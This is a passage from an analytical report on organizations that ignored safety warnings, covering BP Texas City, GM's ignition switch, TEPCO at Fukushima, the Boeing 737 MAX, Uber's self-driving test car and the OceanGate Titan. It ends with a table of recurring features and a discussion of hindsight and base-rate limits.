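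In the Texas City refinery's bonus plan for 2003 and 2004, cost targets made up half of the total and safety made up 10 percent, based entirely on the injury rate. The refinery had previously rewarded managers for closing overdue actions on process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks. BP removed this from the bonus formula in 2003, and the share of actions closed on time fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004.

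Some of the bad news from Texas City never reached senior executives in London. Staff combined the figures from different refineries at each level of reporting, so the executives could not see how Texas City compared with the others. A 2004 report to BP's chief executive praised "real advancements" in safety and left out the three deaths and three major accidents at Texas City. Vaughan described the same kind of structural secrecy at NASA.

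The executives in charge of refining heard the main Telos findings in February 2005, so secrecy explains only part of BP's inaction. BP's head of safety for refining later told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. They mistakenly gave the injury rates more weight than the Telos findings.

Vague warnings were part of the problem at Texas City. The heading in the safety plan, "Texas City kills someone", was accurate but did not specify what to repair. Managers responded sincerely by enforcing rules about lifting and working at heights. BP engineers gave a much more specific warning in 2002, when they proposed connecting the unit's stack to a flare, which would have burned off the escaping vapor safely. Flammable material had already escaped from the same stack eight times, but BP chose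 a cheaper option. Managers also knew before the restart that the tower's level gauge was faulty, but nobody repaired it.

Operators had also become used to filling the tower above the range its gauge could measure. They had done so in more than three-quarters of the startups over the previous five years without reporting it, and nothing bad had happened.

### The dispute over BP's budget cuts

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting and production pressure had damaged safety at Texas City. BP disagreed. According to EHS Today's *CSB*, BP's spokesman pointed out that the company's own investigation had not named budget decisions as a root cause. Baker and his colleagues interviewed more than 700 people but did not find enough evidence to tell whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects.

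BP's maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns, which are a sign of earlier neglect. In late 2004 executives asked for another 25 percent cut in the refinery's capital budget. The head of the refinery argued that the cut was too deep and recovered less than half of the money.

The evidence that years of cuts left the Texas City refinery in worse condition is strong, since BP's own analysts said so in 2002. The evidence is much weaker that an executive considered a particular danger and decided it cost too much to fix. An order to cut every budget by a quarter can leave a danger unfixed without any such decision, because the executive never sees the faulty gauge and the supervisor who does see it has no money to repair it.

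The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, published in March 2025, lists 25 of the board's 26 recommendations as closed. In the remaining one, the board asks the US workplace safety regulator to make companies review the safety effects of mergers, staff changes and budget cuts beforehand. Such a rule would move the burden of proof to whoever proposes a budget cut.

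### A stalling car as an inconvenience

GM's faulty ignition switch turned so easily that a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which stalled the engine. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that stalling disabled the power steering, anti-lock brakes and airbags. The airbags stopped working because GM had designed them to inflate only when the key was in "run". The same fault could therefore cause a crash, by disabling the power steering, and leave the driver without an airbag.

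GM heard about the stalls soon after it launched the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2004, but did not recall the car until February 2014. GM then hired a former federal prosecutor to find out why. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes committees that considered the switch without fixing it. Valukas's team interviewed more than 230 people and reviewed over 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM’s fatal ignition switch flaws*.

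GM made its most damaging mistake early. Its engineers did not connect the loose switch with the airbags, and they classified the stalls as a matter of "customer convenience", according to the ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* They also wrongly believed drivers could still steer a stalled car, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

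Classing the fault as an inconvenience affected GM's response, because a carmaker has to fix a safety defect but can weigh the cost of fixing an inconvenience. In 2005 GM staff considered several changes to the switch and key and rejected them, partly because of the cost. Valukas found no evidence that any employee had explicitly traded off safety against cost, which is easy to believe because the people comparing the costs did not think safety was involved.

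### The words GM staff avoided

GM also trained its staff to avoid words that might look bad in a lawsuit or attract regulators. They were to write "issue", "condition" or "matter" instead of "problem", "does not perform to design" instead of "defect", and "has potential safety implications" instead of "safety". Slides from 2008 also warned against terms such as "deathtrap".

Some of this had a reasonable motive. An engineer who calls a rattling door a deathtrap in an email may be exaggerating, and a lawyer could later read the email to a jury. But a rule against the word "safety" is much harder to justify. Somebody skimming fifty files for urgent ones could easily pass over a "condition" that "does not perform to design".

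An early draft of a GM bulletin to dealers said the cars could "stall". GM removed the word from the version it sent to dealers and the federal car safety regulator in December 2005, according to CNNMoney. Without that word, a dealer or regulator would have had less reason to think that a loose key was dangerous.

The rules on wording probably did not cause the original mistake. The engineers who classified the stalls as a convenience issue seem to have believed they were one, and they would not have learned about the airbags from plainer language. But someone else who read "the engine cuts out at highway speed" might have wondered what else stopped working and made the connection sooner.

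Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan but nobody intends to carry it out. Another witness in the inquiry described the "GM salute", with arms crossed and fingers pointing at other people, to show that the responsibility belonged to someone else. The inquiry concluded that this attitude "permeated the Cobalt investigation for years" (GM Authority, 2014).

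The GM nod, in which everybody accepts a proposal but nobody acts on it, is a form of token listening. It is harder to fight than a refusal, which an engineer can appeal, because the engineer may wait months before realizing that nobody is working on the proposal.

GM's investigators looked into the problem but made little progress. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that a product safety team tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot, and that company lawyers failed to heed warnings that GM might have to pay punitive damages. Engineers passed the issue to investigators, who passed it to lawyers, but no one took it to the most senior executives. GM forced out 15 employees after the inquiry, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released*.

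### Doubts about the GM inquiry

Valukas was chairman of a law firm that worked for GM, and GM had an interest in an account that blamed disorganization instead of concealment. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, told him he had left out evidence that senior GM managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. In its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, the group added that stalling had led to more than 300 safety recalls, and that GM had lost a court case over whether a loss of power on the road was a safety defect.

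This is a strong objection to the idea that GM could have innocently mistaken stalling for an inconvenience. Somebody at GM certainly knew better. The engineers working on the Cobalt may not have, since a company can lose a lawsuit without its switch designers hearing about it. But GM's lawyers handled both the old case and the new crashes, so ignorance is a weaker excuse for them.

GM at first linked the switch to 13 deaths. It counted mainly deaths in head-on crashes where the airbags failed to inflate, and left out other crashes that might have followed a stall. GM then set up a compensation fund under the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, as DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report* describes. The fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. In 2015 GM paid $900 million to settle a federal criminal case.

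### TEPCO's tsunami calculation

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi plant, whose main buildings stood about 10 meters above sea level. The water disabled the electrical equipment that kept the reactors cool, and three melted down. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake but stood on higher ground, shut down safely.

In 2008, three years before the Fukushima disaster, TEPCO was reviewing its defenses because a 2007 earthquake had damaged another of its plants. That March, a subsidiary projected that a tsunami of up to 15.7 meters could hit Fukushima Daiichi, according to Claims Journal's *Japan Court Acquits Utility Executives in Fukushima Disaster* (2023).

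The projection relied on a 2002 government assessment, in which a panel of earthquake researchers concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the deep trench off Japan's Pacific coast, including off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one. TEPCO's analysts took a model of the earthquake that caused a deadly 1896 tsunami farther north and moved it to the part of the trench off Fukushima. They then ran simulations with the fault in slightly different positions and at different angles. The figure of 15.7 meters was the highest water level at the site in any simulation.

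Engineers took this result to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division. In July 2008 he decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study whether the assumptions behind the result were sound. TEPCO did not build a higher sea wall or waterproof the key equipment while it waited, and the society had not finished its study when the tsunami came.

Muto had some grounds for doubt. The standard method for estimating tsunamis, which the same engineering society had published in 2002, assumed no such earthquake off Fukushima and gave a wave height of less than 6 meters. The government's panel had rated its confidence in parts of its assessment as fairly low. A company that redesigned its plants after every alarming calculation would waste a lot of money and might weaken its defenses against more likely dangers. On this view, it was careful engineering to ask independent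 experts to settle the matter.

But uncertainty can also be a reason to act. Suppose protecting the plant would have cost ¥100 billion. In 2022 a court put TEPCO's losses from the accident at about ¥13.3 trillion. Under the rule that a precaution should cost less than the loss it is expected to prevent, protection was worth buying if it lowered the chance of the accident by more than about 1 in 133 (¥100 billion divided by ¥13.3 trillion).

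The 2002 assessment put the chance of a large tsunami earthquake at about 6 percent over 30 years for any one stretch of the trench. Someone who gave this figure only a one-in-seven chance of being right, and otherwise assumed no risk, would put the chance at nearly 0.9 percent, or about 1 in 117. At that level of risk, protection would be just worth its cost, assuming that the plant ran for another 30 years and the protection worked. TEPCO did not know in 2008 what a meltdown would cost, but it knew the loss would be enormous.

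Further study can be worth doing too, but it doesn't protect anyone until it is finished, and TEPCO's study had no early deadline for a decision. In the meantime, TEPCO kept its old assumption of a 6-meter wave, as Babcock & Wilcox had kept its old operating instructions.

### What the Japanese courts decided

Courts spent more than five years disagreeing about whether TEPCO's managers should have acted on the estimate.

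| Date | Court | Question | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court | Were three executives criminally negligent? | No |
| June 2022 | Supreme Court | Must the state compensate residents? | No |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Must former executives repay TEPCO's losses? | Yes, four must pay ¥13.3 trillion |
| January 2023 | Tokyo High Court | Were the three criminally negligent? | No |
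| March 2025 | Supreme Court | Were the two surviving defendants criminally negligent? | No |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | Must the former executives repay TEPCO's losses? | No |

The July 2022 ruling came from a lawsuit by TEPCO's shareholders. The judges found that the 2002 assessment had "a considerable scientific reliability" and reached a similar view of the 15.7-meter estimate, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). They accepted that Muto could reasonably ask for a study but blamed him for leaving the plant unprotected until it was finished. They thought that waterproofing the important buildings and rooms could have prevented the disaster.

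The Supreme Court had taken a different view the month before, in the residents' case against the state. According to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, the court considered the tsunami calculation reasonable. But most of the judges reasoned that a sea wall built to that estimate would probably not have kept out the real tsunami, which was much larger than predicted and came from a different direction. This weakens the case for a wall more than the case for waterproofing, because waterproofing does not depend on predicting where the water will arrive.

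The criminal case concerned the deaths of more than 40 hospital patients during the evacuation. AFP's *Acquittal of Fukushima operator ex-bosses finalised* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the Supreme Court finalised the acquittals of Muto and Ichiro Takekuro, another former vice president. The third defendant, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died the year before. According to Newsday, the court held that the executives could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size.

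On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court cancelled the ¥13.3 trillion order as well, according to the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center's *News Watch*. The shareholders had asked for over ¥23 trillion, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The former executives owed TEPCO nothing under that ruling, although the company remained liable to people harmed by the accident.

The courts decided a narrower question than the one Muto faced in 2008. A court needs strong proof before it imprisons someone or orders them to pay trillions of yen, and it is right to ask whether a particular person could have foreseen a particular wave. An engineer needs much less evidence to decide to waterproof a generator room. At odds of 1 in 133, which are too low for any court to convict on, the waterproofing would have paid for itself.

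## The 737 MAX, Uber's self-driving car and the Titan submersible, 2018 to 2023

Unlike TEPCO's engineers, who gave an executive a clear estimate of the danger, the Boeing engineers who came closest to predicting the two 737 MAX crashes only asked colleagues questions, and got reassuring but wrong answers. A manager at Uber warned executives more bluntly in an email five days before one of the company's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. OceanGate, which took paying passengers down to the wreck of the Titanic, fired the employee who reported faults in its submersible.

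### MCAS and its single sensor

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than the previous 737's and in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, when a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An aircraft stalls if this angle gets too large.

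On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave a falsely high reading of the aircraft's angle of attack. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019, killing 157. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes in detail what led to the crashes. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it using internal records from Boeing and the FAA.

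The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing let MCAS act at low speed too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not analyze what would happen if a part of the revised system failed.

Boeing had already built a safer version for an Air Force tanker.

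| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors feeding MCAS | At least two | One on each flight |
| Response to a high reading | Moves the stabilizer once | Can move it repeatedly |
| How pilots stop it | Pull back on the stick | Recognize a stabilizer fault and flip two cutout switches |

Relying on one sensor is dangerous in a large fleet even if failures are very rare. Suppose a sensor gives a falsely high reading on one flight in a million, and 5,000 aircraft each make four flights a day. The fleet would make 7.3 million flights a year, and MCAS would misfire on about seven of them. If two sensors had to agree, and they failed independently, it would misfire about once in 137,000 years. In practice a single maintenance error could affect both sensors, but a second sensor would still remove most of the risk.

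Boeing could justify relying on a single sensor only if pilots would quickly correct a misfire. It assumed they would recognize the problem as a runaway stabilizer, an emergency they already knew, and respond within four seconds.

### Warnings about the fault that caused the crashes

In November 2012, a Boeing engineer emailed two test pilots about simulator tests of such a misfire. One pilot, with a colleague's help, had reacted in about four seconds, but another had taken more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", the FAA's term for failures likely to kill several people and destroy the aircraft. The engineer asked whether pilots who knew about MCAS would react quickly enough, or whether Boeing should assume some would not.

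Boeing chose the more optimistic assumption. Six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 repeated the ten-second result but rated the failure as less than catastrophic if pilots were trained and worked as a team. Boeing also withheld the knowledge that the engineer had asked about. On 30 March 2016, hours after two program leaders approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the change to MCAS. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew.

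On 17 December 2015 an engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures" or whether something checked the reading. MCAS had no such check. The same engineer raised concerns again in June 2016, after MCAS had worked against a test pilot's attempts to adjust the stabilizer.

Over the next nine days, Boeing staff discussed the problem by email. When someone asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", with the stabilizer far out of position, as happened on both flights that crashed.

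Participants in a meeting on 22 June concluded that Boeing did not need to redesign MCAS to handle a faulty sensor. According to the minutes, other systems would also react to the failure, and MCAS was "small in comparison".

These exchanges barely count as internal warnings, because the engineers mostly asked whether a danger existed rather than saying it did. A question is easier to raise than an objection, but also easier to dismiss, because a confident answer seems to settle it.

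Boeing considered this concern and rejected it. It told the committee that its experts had judged that crews could manage repeated activation with well-understood techniques. The experts could have tested that judgment but did not. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests left out the many other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time.

Whether one sensor was enough depended on how fast pilots would react, but Boeing did not consider the two questions together. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, was one of the two leaders who approved the stronger MCAS. He told the committee he had not known that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. Teal had an obvious interest in saying so, but his account fits Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy.

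The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS misfired on the same aircraft. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely. Boeing was right that pilots could overcome a misfire, but this crew needed help from someone who would not normally be there. The captain reported the warning lights but not the use of the switches, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

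### Warnings about other things

In 2019, Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who had worked on the MAX's cockpit systems, complained internally at Boeing that managers had rejected a feature called synthetic airspeed. It estimates an aircraft's speed from other measurements, including ground speed, wind and angle of attack. Engineers had proposed the feature by 2013, and Boeing's 787 already had it.

Synthetic airspeed uses the angle-of-attack sensors, so losing the estimate could have given the Lion Air pilots a clue that a sensor had failed. That clue would probably have helped less on the Ethiopian flight, where the pilots diagnosed the sensor problem correctly. The proposal was for a general improvement to the aircraft and was not a warning about MCAS.

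Managers rejected synthetic airspeed because of its cost and because the FAA might then have required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

The same worry influenced how Boeing described MCAS. In June 2013 employees agreed to present it as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact". This is strong evidence that money influenced what Boeing told regulators and pilots, but much weaker evidence that anyone knowingly accepted a crash, since the employees seem to have been thinking about paperwork and training costs.

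In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 program, to warn that schedule pressure was harming quality and safety. "Frankly right now all my internal warning bells are going off", he wrote. More than three dozen unfinished aircraft were standing outside the factory, waiting for parts.

Campbell met Pierson five weeks later. According to Pierson, he told Campbell that the military would have stopped production in such conditions, and Campbell replied that the military was not a profit-making organization. Boeing kept increasing production.

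The Lion Air crash in October was not caused by the factory problems Pierson had warned about, though it seemed to prove him right. A repair shop in Florida had rebuilt the aircraft's faulty sensor, and a mechanic in Indonesia had fitted it the day before the crash. Stopping the production line would have kept some aircraft out of service without correcting the software. His warning better fits an accident in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight. The NTSB found that the aircraft had left the Renton factory without the bolts that should have held the panel in place.

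### Boeing staff who acted for the regulator

The engineer who asked about the sensor in 2015 was also one of about 1,500 Boeing employees whom the FAA authorized to check the company's designs for the agency. Such delegation is normal in aviation, and it resembles the way AI companies assess their own models. Manufacturers know their products better than regulators do, and US airlines had just one passenger death between 2010 and 2018.

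These engineers used to deal regularly with a contact at the FAA. In 2005 the FAA created a program that let Boeing choose and supervise them. Other Boeing staff then passed the engineers' concerns to the agency. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had only about 45 employees, 24 of them engineers.

The FAA also delegated more of the certification work to Boeing as the MAX neared approval. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of 87 tasks, and by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91. A month later the FAA delegated a stabilizer safety analysis that it had originally kept for itself and that covered MCAS.

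At least four of Boeing's authorized representatives knew about the ten-second simulator result, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The engineer who asked about the sensor did not tell the agency either, and no rule required any of them to. In 2017 another representative agreed to wait until 2020 to fix a cockpit alert for disagreeing sensors, although Boeing knew the alert did not work on most MAX aircraft.

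Some of these employees may have been afraid to speak. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. But they could have stayed silent about MCAS even without fear, because an engineer whose colleagues have just explained that something is safe has little reason to take it to a regulator.

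Boeing gave the FAA some information about MCAS. The company said it had told the agency many times about the system's expansion to low speeds, and FAA staff watched it work in test flights. After the Lion Air crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had shared but no rule violations.

An international review commissioned by the FAA concluded that information about MCAS had reached separate groups within the agency in fragments. It also concluded that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have realized that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' main control over the nose. Putting the fragments together was harder because the engineers who knew the most worked for Boeing and had no duty to volunteer their doubts.

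### Robbie Miller's email to Uber's executives

Uber tested self-driving cars on public roads in Arizona with much less outside supervision. Its program is the closest precedent for today's AI developers, because a software company was testing an unfinished system among the public and relying on a person to catch the system's mistakes.

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, emailed a warning about the company's self-driving cars. According to Gizmodo Australia, he sent it to Eric Meyhofer, who ran the self-driving unit, Jon Thomason, the unit's vice president of software, and five other executives and lawyers. The technology news site The Information published it that December after checking the email's claims with current and former staff, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018).

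According to Smart Cities Dive, Miller wrote that the cars were "hitting things every 15,000 miles" and that drivers had to take control every one to three miles. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes his claim that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". He also complained that Uber had been slow to investigate incidents, including one in which a car drove onto a sidewalk.

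His figures imply that drivers took control 5,000 to 15,000 times for every collision. Many of those interventions were probably minor, but Uber depended heavily on its drivers' attention. Miller thought the drivers were part of the problem, because some appeared to lack proper training or vetting.

The Uber manager proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). Uber had cut back to one safety driver per car less than five months before the crash, Fortune (2019) reported, while GM's self-driving company, Cruise, used two.

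### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The car was traveling at 45 mph and was roughly 370 feet away when it detected her.

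Uber had not programmed the car to react to people crossing outside a crosswalk, according to Smart Cities Dive, and the software kept reclassifying Herzberg. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when she was about 80 feet away.

By then it was too late for the car to avoid Herzberg. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard when braking could only soften a collision, and left that braking to the driver. The driver had been looking down toward her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

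Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking. With those systems off and only one person in the car, pedestrians had little protection if the software failed and the driver looked away.

The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. But it also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture and found that the company had done too little about "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Other factors it listed included Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

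The second person Miller proposed putting in the car might have watched the road or told the driver to put her phone away. His proposal therefore addressed the safeguard that failed, the driver's attention to the road, although he did not predict that the software would fail to identify someone crossing it.

Uber's self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, according to Fortune. The NTSB found that it lacked staff with backgrounds in safety management. Miller's email therefore went to lawyers and the executives responsible for developing the cars, and there was no safety office to assess his claims and respond.

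Five days, including a weekend, gave Uber little time to hire and train more drivers. But it could have stopped testing with a single instruction, as it did after the crash. It is less clear whether Miller's figures alone justified stopping, because many of the collisions may have been minor. Uber could also have run only as many cars as it could staff with two people each, which would have reduced its test miles without ending the program.

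### David Lochridge and the Titan

In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, gave managers an inspection report on the Titan, a submersible the company was developing to reach the Titanic, about 3,800 meters down. According to a claim he later filed in court, OceanGate had not scanned the carbon-fiber hull for hidden flaws, and the window's manufacturer would certify the window only to 1,300 meters. OceanGate fired him within days of the report.

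Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, which handles cases of retaliation against employees who report dangers. OceanGate sued him for allegedly sharing confidential information, and they settled later that year.

The Titan imploded on a dive to the Titanic in June 2023, killing all five people on board, including Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive. In August 2025 the U.S. Coast Guard published a report of more than 300 pages with 17 safety recommendations (*Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025).

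The investigators concluded that OceanGate could have prevented the deaths. It had used an uncertified hull, failed to investigate structural anomalies from earlier dives and stored the Titan in conditions that probably weakened it, according to PortNews.

Lochridge had not inspected the hull that failed, because OceanGate later scrapped the first one and built another. But the second hull was also carbon fiber, and OceanGate again took passengers down without independent certification, so his warning about how the company worked still applied five years later.

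The Coast Guard also found that OSHA had not properly followed up Lochridge's complaint. The Maritime Executive reports that if OSHA had done so, OceanGate might have complied with regulations or abandoned its Titanic dives. That is far from certain. OSHA does not certify submersibles, so it could have helped most by making sure that the Coast Guard acted on Lochridge's concerns. The report recommends better communication between the two agencies.

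The Coast Guard's final report on the Titan implosion singled out OceanGate's CEO, Rush, for inadequate oversight. People had warned him repeatedly (Deliso, 2025). Former employees testified that the company routinely put profit before safety and silenced critics (Michigan Public, 2025).

However, Rush was on board when the Titan imploded, so he probably did not think the hull would fail. Although commercial pressure may have made him less willing to listen, he was risking his own life as well as other people's. That kind of personal risk may prompt pilots to speak up, but Rush ignored warnings despite it.

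### What happened to the people who warned

Lochridge suffered the clearest retaliation. The Coast Guard found that OceanGate had intimidated employees who raised concerns, including by filing a "SLAPP lawsuit against a whistleblower", according to DredgeWire's *OceanGate Submersible Implosion Findings* (2025). A SLAPP is a lawsuit meant to silence a critic through the cost and worry of defending it. Other employees could see that speaking up might get them sued too.

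Pierson got a meeting but saw no improvement, and he retired early from Boeing before the Lion Air crash. Miller left Uber for another job the same month he sent his email, and there is no sign that the company pushed him out. He may have found it easier to be blunt because he was leaving, so his case is poor evidence of how Uber would have treated someone who stayed.

There is also no sign that Boeing punished the engineers who asked about MCAS. Colleagues answered their questions, which made the concern seem resolved. Protection from retaliation might have helped Lochridge, but these engineers needed someone with the authority to demand that those answers be tested.

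Boeing rewarded staff for keeping to the schedule. After the MAX's first flight in January 2016, the company gave Teal restricted stock options in appreciation of his work.

Pierson had left Boeing before the Lion Air crash, and Lochridge had left OceanGate before the Titan imploded, so neither could still press his concerns from inside the company. Miller had little time to follow up his email before he left Uber. But people who have left a company are freer to testify and talk to journalists, so their stories are more likely to become public.

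## Which features predict that a warning will be ignored

Explanations of ignored warnings keep returning to the same few features of the organization or of the person who warned. Seven of them are specific enough to check against the ten main cases from the DC-10 to the Titan:

- Reversed burden of proof: the people who were worried had to show that the activity was unsafe.
- Boundary: the person who warned and the person who decided worked for different companies or departments.
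- Missing numbers: decision makers asked for figures or proof that nobody had.
- Earlier successes: people treated past survival as evidence of safety.
- Fixed date: acting on the warning would have meant missing a particular date.
- No independent power to stop: nobody who knew about the warning could halt the activity without the consent of those responsible for schedule and cost.
- Low rank: the person who warned was junior and could not easily reach the people deciding.

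| Case | Reversed burden | Boundary | Missing numbers | Earlier successes | Fixed date | No power to stop | Low rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Challenger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Columbia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Texas City | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
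| GM switch | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Fukushima | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| 737 MAX | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Uber | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Titan | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |

"Partly" means the feature affected only part of the case or the evidence is mixed, and "no" includes cases where the record gives no sign of the feature. Several entries are debatable.

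The most common feature is that nobody independent had the power to stop the work. The DC-10 is the one clear exception, because the FAA could have ordered changes to the door and floor but chose not to. Giving somebody the power to stop therefore doesn't guarantee that they will use it.

Fixed deadlines and demands for missing numbers are much rarer than the fame of the Challenger case suggests. Babcock & Wilcox, GM and TEPCO had months or years to respond, and their problem was more that no deadline ever forced anyone to decide.

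Nobody in the table was very junior. Applegate and Lochridge were directors, Dunn and Miller were managers, and the head of the Texas City refinery shared his staff's fears. This pattern may be due more to gaps in the records than to how organizations treat warnings, because a junior employee who mentions a danger to a supervisor and gets no answer rarely leaves a memo for investigators to find.

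Challenger has six of the seven features and Uber only one, partly because Vaughan and the two shuttle inquiries developed many of these ideas while studying NASA. At Uber, a manager sent executives a blunt email directly, with figures, so someone using this list would have had little reason to expect them to leave the cars on the road.

### The cases that are missing

Every case in the table ended in disaster, so the table cannot show that any of these features predicts inaction. To test a feature, we would also need to know how often it was present when people acted on a warning, and when they ignored one and no disaster followed. The STS-121 launch, which went ahead safely despite two objections, is one of the few well-documented cases of an ignored warning with no disaster.

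Suppose that managers ignore half of all warnings, and that nine in ten of the ignored warnings came up against a record of earlier successes. Almost any organization that is still operating has such a record, so nine in ten of the warnings that managers heeded may have come up against one too. In that case, knowing about the record doesn't help us predict whether managers will ignore a warning, and the chance stays at 50 percent. If only three in ten of the heeded warnings had faced such a record, the chance would rise to 75 percent. We can roughly estimate the share for ignored warnings from the table, but not the share for heeded ones.

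Barkett and colleagues concede that the full evidence for their theory exists only after the failure it predicts. They find some support in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023), a review of 33 studies that they describe as showing consistent evidence of normalization of deviance in every industry it examined. But the review could hardly have found anything else, because Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues searched four databases for the phrase "normalization of deviance" and close variants, then discarded papers that did not apply the idea. An industry where nobody had noticed normalization of deviance would not have appeared.

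The 33 studies also contain little new data. Thirteen are purely conceptual, and many of the rest analyze accident reports or single cases. Sedlar and colleagues found production pressure in 11 of 14 papers on healthcare, but this count reflects what authors chose to write about, not how often production pressure leads to harm. One researcher did the coding. Sedlar and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call their model preliminary and untested.

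Investigators can reduce the problem by studying ordinary work as well as accidents. *Rethinking learning from incidents in healthcare* proposes that hospital investigators check electronic records to see how often staff take the same step when nothing goes wrong. At Texas City, for instance, operators routinely filled the tower above the range of its gauge, so this habit alone cannot explain why the explosion happened when it did.

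### Reading a memo when you know the ending

Hindsight makes the missing cases harder to notice. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who had been told that the British won gave a British victory a 57 percent chance, compared with about 34 percent among people who did not know the result. In a second experiment, he asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they did not, but knowing it still influenced their answers. Attempts to repeat the original experiment have had mixed results, so the exact size of the effect deserves little weight.

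A written warning offers some protection from this bias, because its words do not change after the accident. Dunn wrote that operators might uncover the core, more than a year before they did. But knowing the outcome still affects which memo an investigator picks out of the files and how convincing it seems.

### How a good filter can still miss a disaster

Suppose employees of a large company raise 1,000 concerns in a year, and ten of them describe a danger that will cause a disaster unless someone acts. The company sorts the concerns very well, flagging 90 percent of those ten and only 10 percent of the others.

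| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 891 | 892 |
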